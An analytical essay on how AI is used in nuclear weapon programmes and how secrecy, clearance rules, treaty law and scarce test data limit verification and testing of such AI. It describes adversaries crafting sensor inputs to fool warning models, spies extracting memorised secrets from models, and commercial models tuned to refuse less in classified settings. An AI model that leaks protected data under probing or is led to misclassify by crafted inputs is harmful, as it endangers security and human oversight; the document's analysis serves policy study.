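# Trust, secrecy and verification in governing AI in nuclear weapon programmes

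## What is AI used for in nuclear weapon programmes?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and bars its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. The remaining four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. A nuclear weapon programme here means the whole enterprise that designs, builds, maintains, deploys and commands a state's nuclear weapons. All nine states have shown interest in advanced artificial intelligence for their armed forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), and the United States now openly uses it in work on the weapons themselves.

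### Warheads, delivery systems, platforms and command

The warhead is the explosive device. Three American laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) develop and maintain US warheads under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency of the Department of Energy. Much of their work is "stockpile stewardship", which means using simulations, experiments and old test records to check whether ageing warheads remain safe and would still work. The delivery system, such as a ballistic missile, takes the warhead to its target. The platform carries the delivery system, as a submarine carries the Trident II missile.

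Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects these parts. It consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the American version has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The US and Russia still run large networks from the Cold War, while China has a simpler one with less old hardware. India and Pakistan keep theirs small and close to the political leadership. Many American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so an AI tool that a military buys for conventional operations may also handle nuclear information.

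### Eight functions

In February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington and sorted the possible uses of AI into eight functions. Five are the standard functions of NC3, and the participants added research and development, communications, and diagnostics and maintenance. The list appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), along with a background paper by Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who once worked on strategic stability for the Pentagon's Joint Staff.

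Research and development covers the simulation of explosions, ageing and safety. An AI model with access to decades of test results could help designers evaluate more candidate designs in less time. Long expects the states with the longest test records to gain most, above all the US. He sees China as a possible exception. It has the money and computers but far fewer test results, so new data or a return to full-scale testing could speed up its design work considerably.

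Situation monitoring ranges from general intelligence to early warning of a missile attack. American early warning already combines infrared and radar data with a good deal of automation. AI could compare a suspicious signal with past launches, or combine it with intelligence on how ready the other side's forces are. Long thinks the added risk of a false alarm is modest compared with the risk in the present system. Others at the roundtable warned that using AI to combine early-warning data could make an accidental error more likely, but neither side offered measurements.

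AI is already used for planning in the way Long describes. Satellites produce far more images than people can examine, so the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning to do the first sorting, and military planners use the results for both nuclear and conventional targeting. Software could also help plan bomber routes.

The use of AI in decision-making makes most people nervous. An American president today has a paper binder of options, known as the Black Book. Long imagines it changing in steps: the same pages on a tablet, then links to databases, then software that predicts what the president wants to know, then software that recommends a course of action with pros and cons. No single step looks outrageous, but each takes the president a little further from the binder. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any rule that mentions only the final decision.

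In communications, AI could find a surviving route for a launch order if an attack has cut some of the links to submarines, bombers and missile crews. Diagnostics and maintenance includes predicting which component of a missile or radio will fail, so that crews can replace it in time. Force management covers logistics, training and readiness, and AI agents could track routine updates to cryptographic keys. Long rates the risks of this sort of work as modest or negligible, and thinks AI might even prevent mistakes like the US Air Force's mishandling of nuclear weapons and components in 2007.

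Force direction is the issuing of orders to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. If a missile fails at launch, AI could look for another that can reach the same target, work out which target would then go uncovered, and judge whether the swap is worth it. Long puts this kind of autonomy at the risky end of his scale, even if a human must authorise it. Automatic launch would go further, and it has a partial precedent in Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system. Once someone had switched Perimetr on and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. The Soviet Union built it because its leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers with advance authority to fire. A government with the same worries might find AI attractive.

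### Written rules and learned models

Perimetr is a rule-based system, an older kind of automation in which programmers write down the instructions. When people say that AI has been in nuclear command since the Cold War, they mostly mean systems of this kind. A simplified warning rule might be to alert the operator if an infrared source is brighter than a set level, stays bright for a set time and climbs. An engineer can read such a rule, see what triggers it and argue about the thresholds. But the system cannot cope with situations its programmers did not foresee, so somebody has to keep rewriting the rules.

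Machine learning replaces the written rule with numbers. To build a model that tells missile launches from forest fires, developers collect many sensor recordings and label each one "launch" or "fire". The model turns a recording into a list of measurements (x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on), multiplies each by its own number (w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on), adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. At first the w's are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. A training program compares each score with the correct label, shifts every w slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The w's are the model weights, the main part of what SIPRI calls parameters. Running the finished model on a new recording is called inference. Some systems keep adjusting their weights after deployment.

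A person can see what a model with three weights relies on. Modern models use deep neural networks, which can have billions of weights and stack many layers of weighted sums, with each layer taking the previous one's output as its input. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know what would make the model mistake a fire for a launch, because no single weight corresponds to a rule. Developers therefore learn about a model mostly by testing it on examples, and it may still behave unexpectedly on examples they haven't tried.

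Large language models are a branch of this family. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text so that they can write, summarise, program and answer questions on almost any subject. SIPRI points out that developers can then "fine-tune" such a model for a specialised job with comparatively little data and expense. This is useful to a weapons laboratory, but it makes the laboratory's AI harder to verify because a model can change soon after it is checked.

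Physics simulation is separate from AI but often runs on the same machines, so a supercomputer at a weapons laboratory does not prove that AI is used in weapon design. A simulation uses equations to calculate what happens when, for example, one warhead explodes near another. Sandia's computers work on that problem, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. Simulation needs very precise arithmetic, which benefits AI much less, and Sandia's managers worry that chipmakers now design mainly for AI.

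### What governments have confirmed

The American laboratories have made the clearest statements about how they use AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) committed the company to putting one of its "reasoning" models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that all three weapons laboratories share. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3, and named studying plutonium ageing as one use. NNSA (2025) also mentioned analysing diagnostic data, designing experiments and running facilities. Saltini and colleagues report that Anthropic, another AI company, has worked with NNSA on a classified project to evaluate how its Claude model performs in the nuclear domain and what risks it poses.

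A more ambitious project began in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. Scientific American reported that the plan for the nuclear stockpile is to search the department's archive and add new measurements. The archive holds the results of classified experiments and weapons tests, as well as unclassified nuclear research, some of it still in handwritten notes or on film. The new measurements can come from experiments that stop short of a nuclear test. *Project Genesis at LLNL*, by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, describes the laboratory's National Ignition Facility as one source. The facility briefly creates temperatures and densities like those in an exploding weapon.

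The first product was Aires Tide, a test vehicle rather than a warhead, which measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced in June that its scientists had designed it with AI on Venado and on Livermore's El Capitan, 3D-printed it, and dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah in May. The agency claims this was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, but it published no breakdown, and the printing may account for much of the saving.

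In September, Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) that Genesis will be used to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production, and that he wants new kinds of weapon beyond those already planned. The AI used for Aires Tide was a commercial frontier model, licensed to the laboratories with safeguards configured for national security work. It runs on classified, air-gapped computers, which are physically separated from outside networks, and only the US government sees its output. Williams also wrote that decisions on nuclear use belong to the president alone.

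In July, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that they are due to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, and that their hardware will handle both conventional simulation and AI agents. NNSA has also authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, with Amazon Web Services. Williams explained the move in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* by saying that government can no longer set the pace in computing and has to keep up with industry.

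The public evidence on command and warning is much weaker. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that AI was central to modernising NC3, for handling data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions, with human judgement as the final authority. Saltini and colleagues conclude from his testimony and the laboratories' deals with AI companies that the integration of cutting-edge AI is very probably under way. The deals look like weak evidence for this, since we can infer little about the systems in a warning centre from a model that helps a scientist study plutonium. Military AI analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told the online journal War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI plans, although work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity.

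Official sources give only patchy information about AI in individual weapons. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident II, and describes the land-based Minuteman III as having sophisticated guidance that does not learn. It found signs of AI in maintenance of the B-52, where drones collect data on the aircraft's surface. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear weapons, publishes AI research, including a deep-learning simulation of debris from very fast collisions. Such research shows interest and skill, but not whether weapon designers have ever used the results. In India, the director of a defence laboratory said in 2025 that it uses AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi.

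Saalman judges coverage of the United States the most extensive, with China a distant second. For Russia, SIPRI could cite little beyond reports of AI in air and missile defence. Even the American announcements cover only machines, suppliers and broad purposes. They include no error rates and no account of which model outputs have changed a decision about a warhead.

### What it would mean to govern this

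Governments could agree on limits, such as a ban on AI systems issuing launch orders. In 2024, China and the US affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Governments could also agree on safety standards, such as how often a warning model may raise a false alarm in tests, and exchange data, including reports of AI failures that others might repeat. The Federation of American Scientists offers versions of all three measures as policy options. It also raises a sensible concern about "function creep", in which a tool approved for maintenance comes to be used in decisions without a new review.

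With any of these, a state would need to know whether another is keeping its word, and there are two different ways to address this. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without proving compliance. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement.

Suppose one state tells another that no language model processes its early-warning data. This is a confidence-building measure, and it may calm an adversary who had feared otherwise. That is useful because misperception and poor communication did much to make the Cuban Missile Crisis dangerous. But a lying state would send the same message. To verify the claim, the second state needs evidence that would probably look different if the first were cheating. For a limit on use, this means evidence of what the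 software in the command system does. For a safety standard, it means proof that the test results are real and that the model in service is the one that passed. For shared data, it means some assurance that the sender did not invent records or omit embarrassing ones.

Nuclear inspectors can track measurable material, an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. In another background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains that inspectors in states without nuclear weapons account for all the relevant nuclear material and check that none is missing. This is possible because only a few materials can fuel a bomb and physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody has an equivalent threshold for dangerous AI, which depends on data, training methods and design as well as computing power. The computers that inspectors would most want to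 examine are also among a state's most closely guarded.

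## Why are nuclear weapon programmes confined to a small circle?

Few outsiders could examine the computers used in a nuclear weapon programme, even if a government were willing to let them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and each allows only a small group of vetted people to see how the weapons work. These two limits have different causes, and any plan to share information about AI faces both.

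### Nine states

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count since updated with figures for 2026, breaks the total down by country.

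| State | Estimated warheads, including retired ones | What the government publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | No data on deployed forces since 2023 |
| United States | 5,042 | Stockpile totals for some years, most recently 2023 |
| China | 620 | No total |
| France | 370 | No total since early 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | A ceiling of 260, but no actual figures since 2021 |
| India | 190 | No total |
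| Pakistan | 170 | No total |
| Israel | 90 | Does not acknowledge having any |
| North Korea | 60 | No total |

Most of these numbers are educated guesses. For North Korea, the analysts start with how much fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb) it may have produced. They think North Korea has enough for at least 90 warheads and has assembled about 60.

In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda argues that the circle has stayed small mainly because governments concentrated on stopping many states from amassing fissile material. Inability cannot be the main reason, since plenty of countries without the bomb are richer than North Korea and have better engineers. Nor did the first nuclear powers keep the knowledge secret. Panda writes that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb, knew before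 their first test in July 1945 that there was no essential secret to keep. The physics was becoming common knowledge, and although some of the engineering was difficult, they had no particular reason to think that a determined government would fail at it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain why it was feasible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by monitoring the production of fissile material. The plants that make this material tend to be large or to release detectable traces, so satellites and inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding them. But the final assembly of a weapon could take place in a small laboratory that nobody notices. Monitoring has failed at times. Inspectors largely missed a big secret programme in Iraq before 1991, and governments responded by giving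 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider inspection powers, which apply only in states that consent.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives states without nuclear weapons a reason to forgo them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, these states get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by all parties, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no other state can qualify. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

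The disarmament part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain looks weak. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in May ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row, and that all nine nuclear-armed states are strengthening their arsenals.

Some countries do without nuclear weapons because an ally has promised to defend them with its own. Hays (2026) argues in *On the Precipice* that American guarantees to Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO reduce their incentive to build nuclear weapons, and that the guarantees depend on allies believing that American NC3 works. Allies therefore have a stake in any AI that the US adds to a system they mostly cannot inspect. Their confidence may already be slipping, since in 2025 Germany and several other European states showed interest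 in supplementing the American arrangements with French and British ones.

A government that starts a secret programme also risks sanctions or an attack if someone discovers it. Israel and the US, for example, bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. But other governments may conclude from such attacks that they need nuclear weapons. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend them as a guarantee against attack.

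Cost probably explains less than people suppose. North Korea shows that a poor state can afford a small arsenal if its leaders want one badly enough. The Federation of American Scientists cites a projection that the US will spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade to operate, sustain and modernise its nuclear forces, but that is the cost of remaining a nuclear superpower.

AI could weaken some of these barriers by supplying expertise that a new programme would otherwise have to recruit. Allison and Herzog try to quantify this worry with an index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is a state's ability to hide a weapons programme at time t and D is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, with detection well ahead. P then rises along an S-shaped curve, driven by commercial AI, while D improves in jumps because governments tend to upgrade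 their detection methods after a crisis. If the index rises above zero, the advantage shifts from detection to hiding.

Allison and Herzog make clear that they chose the model's starting values rather than measuring them, so the model cannot predict whether or when this will happen. They also cite a more optimistic scholar, Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to absorb new technology into a nuclear programme, as they often have before. They reply that many states already have people skilled with commercial AI. This seems right, but a state with advice from a chatbot would still be far from having a stock of plutonium.

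### Clearances, need to know and reliability

American rules on who may see nuclear information are unusually strict and date from the Manhattan Project. Congress wrote the project's controls into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and then into the 1954 Act that replaced it. According to a history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists' website, these are the only US statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Most other official secrets are classified under presidential orders.

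The US Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Unlike other government secrets, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide to classify it.

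Many people read "all data" as covering the work of scientists with no connection to the government. On that reading, an AI company might accidentally create Restricted Data if its model derived information about weapon design from public sources.

To see Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after investigating their background. They also need a "need to know", meaning their job requires that particular information. An engineer cleared to work on one warhead cannot simply browse the files on another.

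AI fits badly with this second rule. If a laboratory trains one model on its whole archive, the model may combine facts the laboratory deliberately kept apart, and anyone who can query the model might get answers from files they are not allowed to open. The plan to let AI search the US stockpile archive will need a way to handle this, perhaps separate models or a check of each user's permissions before the system retrieves a document.

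The rules also limit the supply of staff. Hays quotes General Cotton's testimony to Congress that Strategic Command needs AI specialists and computing platforms "across multiple classifications". Few AI specialists have the required clearances, and private developers face restrictions of their own.

Clearance mainly concerns whether someone will keep secrets. People who handle nuclear weapons must also be fit to do so, because the American system rests on what Hays calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never without that order. The US therefore vets those involved in the nuclear mission through a Personnel Reliability Program. Panda admits that the programme has had lapses, but thinks the principle is sound and that the programme should expand as AI enters command systems. He points to public reports of people whose behaviour changed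 after they used AI systems. Nobody has shown that this would happen to a missile crew or a warning analyst, but a check for such changes would be easy to add to the screening.

Britain has a similar category of nuclear information, labelled ATOMIC. The UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), which revises the treaty under which London and Washington share nuclear secrets, puts ATOMIC material in the same class as Restricted Data and "Formerly Restricted Data", an American category that is still classified despite its name. The treaty treats British information as classified from "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE" upwards and American information from "Confidential" upwards, so the governments agreed to write separate procedures for how Americans must protect the British material. Rivals would need to do much more to reconcile their secrecy rules than these two countries, which are the closest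 nuclear allies.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues judge the United States to be the most open of the nine nuclear-armed states about its arsenal, and Israel the least. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly explain how it tests the software that supports them.

### Reasons for the secrecy

Governments have several reasons for keeping nuclear information secret, and they apply to different parts of an AI system.

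The best-known reason for secrecy is to prevent proliferation. If Panda is right about the physics, secrecy only delays a new weapons programme, but a delay of some years is still worth having. This argument applies fully to AI that a laboratory has trained on classified design data. A model can reproduce pieces of its training material, and a file of model weights is much easier to copy than a vault of handwritten notes, so the weights need at least as much protection as the design records. The argument hardly applies to a program that predicts when a radio will fail, or to a warning model that has never been given any information about weapon design.

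Armed forces also want to hide their vulnerabilities. Hays notes that American NC3 is moving from analogue to digital technology, which exposes it to cyber and electronic attacks that the old equipment did not face in the same form. A learned model adds another weakness, since it may misread certain patterns of sensor data. An enemy who knew such a pattern could imitate it to cause a false alarm, or use it to disguise a real launch. Of the reasons for secrecy, this is the most awkward for AI safety, because a list of the inputs that fooled a warning model would be the most useful information both to a rival's engineers trying to make their own models safer and to an attacker.

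Secrecy also helps nuclear forces survive. A missile submarine works as a deterrent only while the other side cannot find it, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI could help an attacker locate hidden weapons. That risk might tempt their owner to fire them before losing them. In AI tools for these forces, the data are usually more sensitive than the software. The code for a maintenance model could be ordinary, but its training records might show when each submarine is in dock and which faults keep it there. An AI tool that is unlikely to cause a nuclear accident can therefore still be hard to show to outsiders.

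Finally, some governments want their rivals to be unsure. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and announced that France would no longer publish the size of its arsenal. SIPRI sees a wider shift among nuclear-armed states towards "strategic ambiguity and opacity". With AI, a government might want an enemy not to know how fast its forces could respond, or how much of the response would be automated. A government that wanted this uncertainty could refuse verification even if inspectors could check its systems without seeing any code.

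### Habit and convenience

Critics of nuclear secrecy say that much of it serves none of these purposes, and the US record of disclosing its stockpile size supports them. The US published its total from 2010 to 2018. The Trump administration stopped in 2019, and the Biden administration resumed publication but then withheld the data for the next three years. In 2024 it released the figure for September 2023, which was 3,748 warheads. It is hard to think of a threat that would explain these reversals, and the decision seems to have depended on who was in office.

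Secrecy can also protect a programme from awkward questions. Americans know that their new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its projected cost because the government has to report delays and overruns, and auditors publish their findings. In 2021 the UK raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and, in the same announcement, stopped publishing the actual numbers. Kristensen and Korda observe that this makes it hard for outsiders to confirm an increase.

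Secrecy may also cause problems inside the circle. Korda warns that the leaders of some nuclear-armed states may not receive accurate data in a crisis. His warning is about a drift towards authoritarian rule, but strict compartments could have a similar effect in a democracy. If only six people are allowed to see how often an AI system fails, and all six work for the office that bought it, reports of the failures may never reach anyone who can act on them.

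The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, which still guides decisions on Restricted Data, says officials should encourage the spread of scientific information because a "free interchange of ideas and criticism" is essential to progress.

The critics' case is strong for stockpile totals and budgets, and probably for summary statistics on how AI systems perform in tests. It is weak for design archives and submarine schedules, where a mistaken release could do irreversible harm. Secrecy covers less in AI than it used to in nuclear technology, because governments built the bomb themselves, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI and sell it commercially. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable concluded that Washington cannot rely on "centralized secrecy" to manage AI. A weapons laboratory can still keep secret its data, the versions of a model it has trained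 on them, and what it does with the results.

### How the law lets others in

Article I of the NPT bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes each other. It also bars them from "in any way" assisting, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or acquire them. The second ban covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the US may help Britain design a warhead but may not give it a finished one.

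The meaning of "control" is disputed. The US keeps an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe for possible use by NATO allies, and Russia claims to have put nuclear weapons in Belarus. Anna Hood's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* (Nautilus Institute, 2026) describes the legality of such nuclear sharing as an intractable problem.

The treaty leaves room for some cooperation on AI safety. Article I would not stop American and Chinese officials from comparing methods for testing a warning model, since China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and a test method is not a weapon. India and Pakistan are harder cases because the treaty defines them as non-nuclear-weapon states, despite their warheads. Giving either of them an AI tool for improving warheads would surely count as assistance. A standard for false alarms would not help anyone make or acquire a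 bomb, but a cautious lawyer might still object because the treaty's phrase "in any way" is broad.

American law is much stricter. The same section of the code that supports open criticism forbids any exchange of Restricted Data with other nations, with exceptions listed in another section, until there are "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against the destructive use of atomic energy. Congress thus made verification the condition for openness, which is a problem because verification requires some openness first.

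The exception for weapons information is narrow. The other nation must already have made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, need the information to improve them, and be contributing materially to mutual defence under an international arrangement. The president must also find that sharing will promote American security without unreasonable risk. Favouring states that already have the bomb makes some sense, since telling them more creates no new nuclear power. But the defence requirement rules out Russia and China, so American officials could show them details of a failed warhead AI only if the government first declassified any Restricted Data they contained.

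Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, which qualified it for the Mutual Defence Agreement it signed with the US in 1958. Under the current text, the two governments exchange information for planning, training, delivery systems and military reactors, and for assessing the nuclear capabilities of potential enemies. Each will also give the other weapons information that the giver judges necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design, develop or build warheads. The text also covers "technical data and technology", and the governments would presumably share an AI model for warhead work under that provision.

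The United States and the United Kingdom signed the latest amendment to their Mutual Defense Agreement on 25 July 2024. The main change was to remove the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, which would otherwise have stopped at the end of 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' note *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). President Biden told Congress that the amendment was consistent with American commitments on Britain's Trident missiles, naval reactors and warhead programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*.

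In a motion, 27 members of the UK Parliament complain that the change ends a regular opportunity for review and claim that the agreement violates Articles I and VI of the NPT. Their complaint about review seems fair. Their claim about Article I looks weak, because that article forbids helping another recognised nuclear-weapon state only if the help amounts to handing over weapons or control of them. Their argument from Article VI, on disarmament, is stronger, though that article obliges states only to negotiate in good faith.

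The agreement widens the circle by only one state. Neither government may pass on what it has received to a third country unless the originating government gives permission or has already shared the same information with that country. If British engineers found a dangerous fault in an AI tool they had built with American data, they might need Washington's consent before warning the French. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* confirms that London and Washington must settle disputes over the rules' meaning through consultation, with no outside tribunal.

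France had tested its own bomb in 1960, but it had no agreement with the US like Britain's. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, reported in the journal Foreign Policy in 1989 that American officials had found a way around their own law in the 1970s to help France. French scientists would describe what they intended to do, and the Americans would indicate when the French were on the wrong track without volunteering the right answer. This became known as "negative guidance". Ullman relied largely on interviews with officials, so the details call for some caution. But the method he described is a warning for anyone who designs an inspection, because someone who can keep asking yes-or-no questions may learn most of what the answers were supposed to hide.

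## How does secrecy limit the testing of AI in these programmes?

A government needs to know how often its own AI fails, even if it tells no one else. Developers learn this mainly by testing a model on examples, and for most products they can collect as many as they like. A nuclear weapon programme has very few real examples of the most important events, and it lets hardly anyone see them.

### Few real cases

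There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so no early-warning system has recorded one. Developers can train a warning model on missile tests and space launches, but most of these involve a single rocket from a known site. They have to simulate the sensor data for an attack by hundreds of missiles, and the simulation will contain their guesses about what the enemy would do.

The shortage of test data is worse for some functions than for others. Parts of missiles and radios fail often enough for engineers to compare a maintenance model's predictions with what happened. A warning system records data every day when there is no attack, which helps to measure false alarms but not missed attacks. Advice to a president is the hardest to test because there have been only a handful of nuclear crises, and historians still argue about which decisions in them were wise. Nobody can label those decisions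 "right" and "wrong" the way a developer labels launches and fires.

Thirty specialists at a February 2025 workshop thought AI most useful where the stakes are low, the measures of success are clear and real data are available (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, 2025). They thought it riskiest where the stakes are high and there is little "ground truth", meaning correct answers known independently of the model. The underlying reason, according to Lin (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, is that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some ground truth to compare it with.

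A model that works well alone may also work badly when combined with other systems. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that many conventional systems feed into NC3. A small error in an intelligence tool could pass through several other models before it reaches a leader, who might not know that AI was involved. Shanahan says no current simulation can capture all of nuclear command during a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

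### How many clean tests are enough?

Some simple statistics show how much testing a nuclear use might require. Suppose a model has the same unknown probability p of failing each test, regardless of its results on the others. The chance of passing n tests in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

After a clean run, testers want to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

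(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

A hundred tests without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than 3 per cent of the time. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 such tests, which would take 82 years at one a day. If the model fails once during testing, they need about 47,000 tests in total.

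Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A warning model that assessed the sky once a minute would make about 10,000 judgements a week, so at that rate it could raise a false alarm every week. To support a claim of less than one false alarm in ten years, testers would need about 16 million independent tests without a false alarm. If developers then retrained the model, its weights would change and, strictly speaking, testers would have to start the count again.

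Field trials usually provide far fewer tests than this. NNSA dropped its AI-designed test vehicle, Aires Tide, twice. Even if both drops went perfectly, the failure rate could be as high as 78 per cent by the exact formula. Engineers would not judge the vehicle by that figure, because they understand how objects fall and take many measurements on each flight. But they understand far less about why a deep network gives the answers it does, so they have to rely much more on counting its failures.

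### The training tape of 1979

Computers can run 30,000 simulated attacks without much trouble. The weak point of the calculation is its assumption of independence, as an American false alarm illustrates.

In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working computer in the US nuclear command system, which then gave a false warning of an attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real. A realistic training tape contains the same data that the sensors would produce in a real attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to see that the warning was false.

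A laboratory testing such an AI would feed it thousands of realistic attack recordings and mark "attack" as the correct answer. A good model would get full marks. In 1979 the same answer to the same data would have been wrong. More recordings would not have revealed the problem, because the laboratory would have marked each one on the assumption that the data came from real sensors.

The error this causes can be large. Suppose one real alert in 1,000 has a cause the simulator leaves out, and the model gets all of these wrong. Its failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit in the example, yet it could pass 30,000 simulated tests without a mistake because none of them would include the missing cause.

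Using several simulators helps, though less than one might hope. Statisticians have a rough correction for tests that come in similar groups:

effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here m is the number of tests in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 30 simulators each supply 1,000 tests and ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 tests give about as much information as 300 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. Testers who have seen no failures also cannot estimate ρ from their results, so they have to guess it.

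Secrecy can make it harder to catch mistaken assumptions in tests of AI. The best remedy is to have several teams build tests from different assumptions. But if only a few cleared teams can take part, and all of them use the same secret estimate of how Russian missiles behave, their tests will share its mistakes.

Armed forces can easily fix part of the 1979 problem without involving the model. They can mark exercise data clearly, and an officer can telephone a radar station to ask whether anything is there. The call helps only if the officer has time to make it and still thinks it worth making. Shanahan warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust machines too much, which he expects to be strongest when people are short of time and under stress.

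### From secret data to secret tests

Much of the real data that a weapons laboratory could use for testing is classified, and anything made with the data tends to become secret too. A model trained on warhead test records needs as much protection as the records because it may reproduce parts of them. The risk is greatest with unusual records, which are common in an archive of one-off experiments, because memorising such a record can be the easiest way to reduce the model's error on it during training.

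The laboratory could question the model to see whether it reveals secrets, but a test that found no leaks would be limited evidence that the model would keep them from a spy. The 3/n bound applies to questions drawn at random from those the model will face, and a spy would choose questions much more carefully.

The test questions may also be secret because they describe real weapons or sensors, and the model's wrong answers may be secret too. Even a failure rate can be sensitive. If a warning model misses 3 per cent of launches on one kind of trajectory, an enemy who learned which kind could use it to avoid detection. When this material is secret, evaluators without clearance cannot repeat the test, look for mistakes in its design or try cases it left out.

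A laboratory could keep secret records out of a model's weights by storing them in a separate database that the model searches. Outsiders could then examine the model without the database, but they still could not test the two together, which is how the laboratory would use them.

Testing the public version of a commercial model is an imperfect substitute for testing the version used in classified work. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic had built models for national security customers that refuse less often when they deal with classified information. Anthropic said only people working in classified environments could use them. A university researcher who measures how often the public Claude refuses or makes things up is therefore studying a related product with different safeguards and different users.

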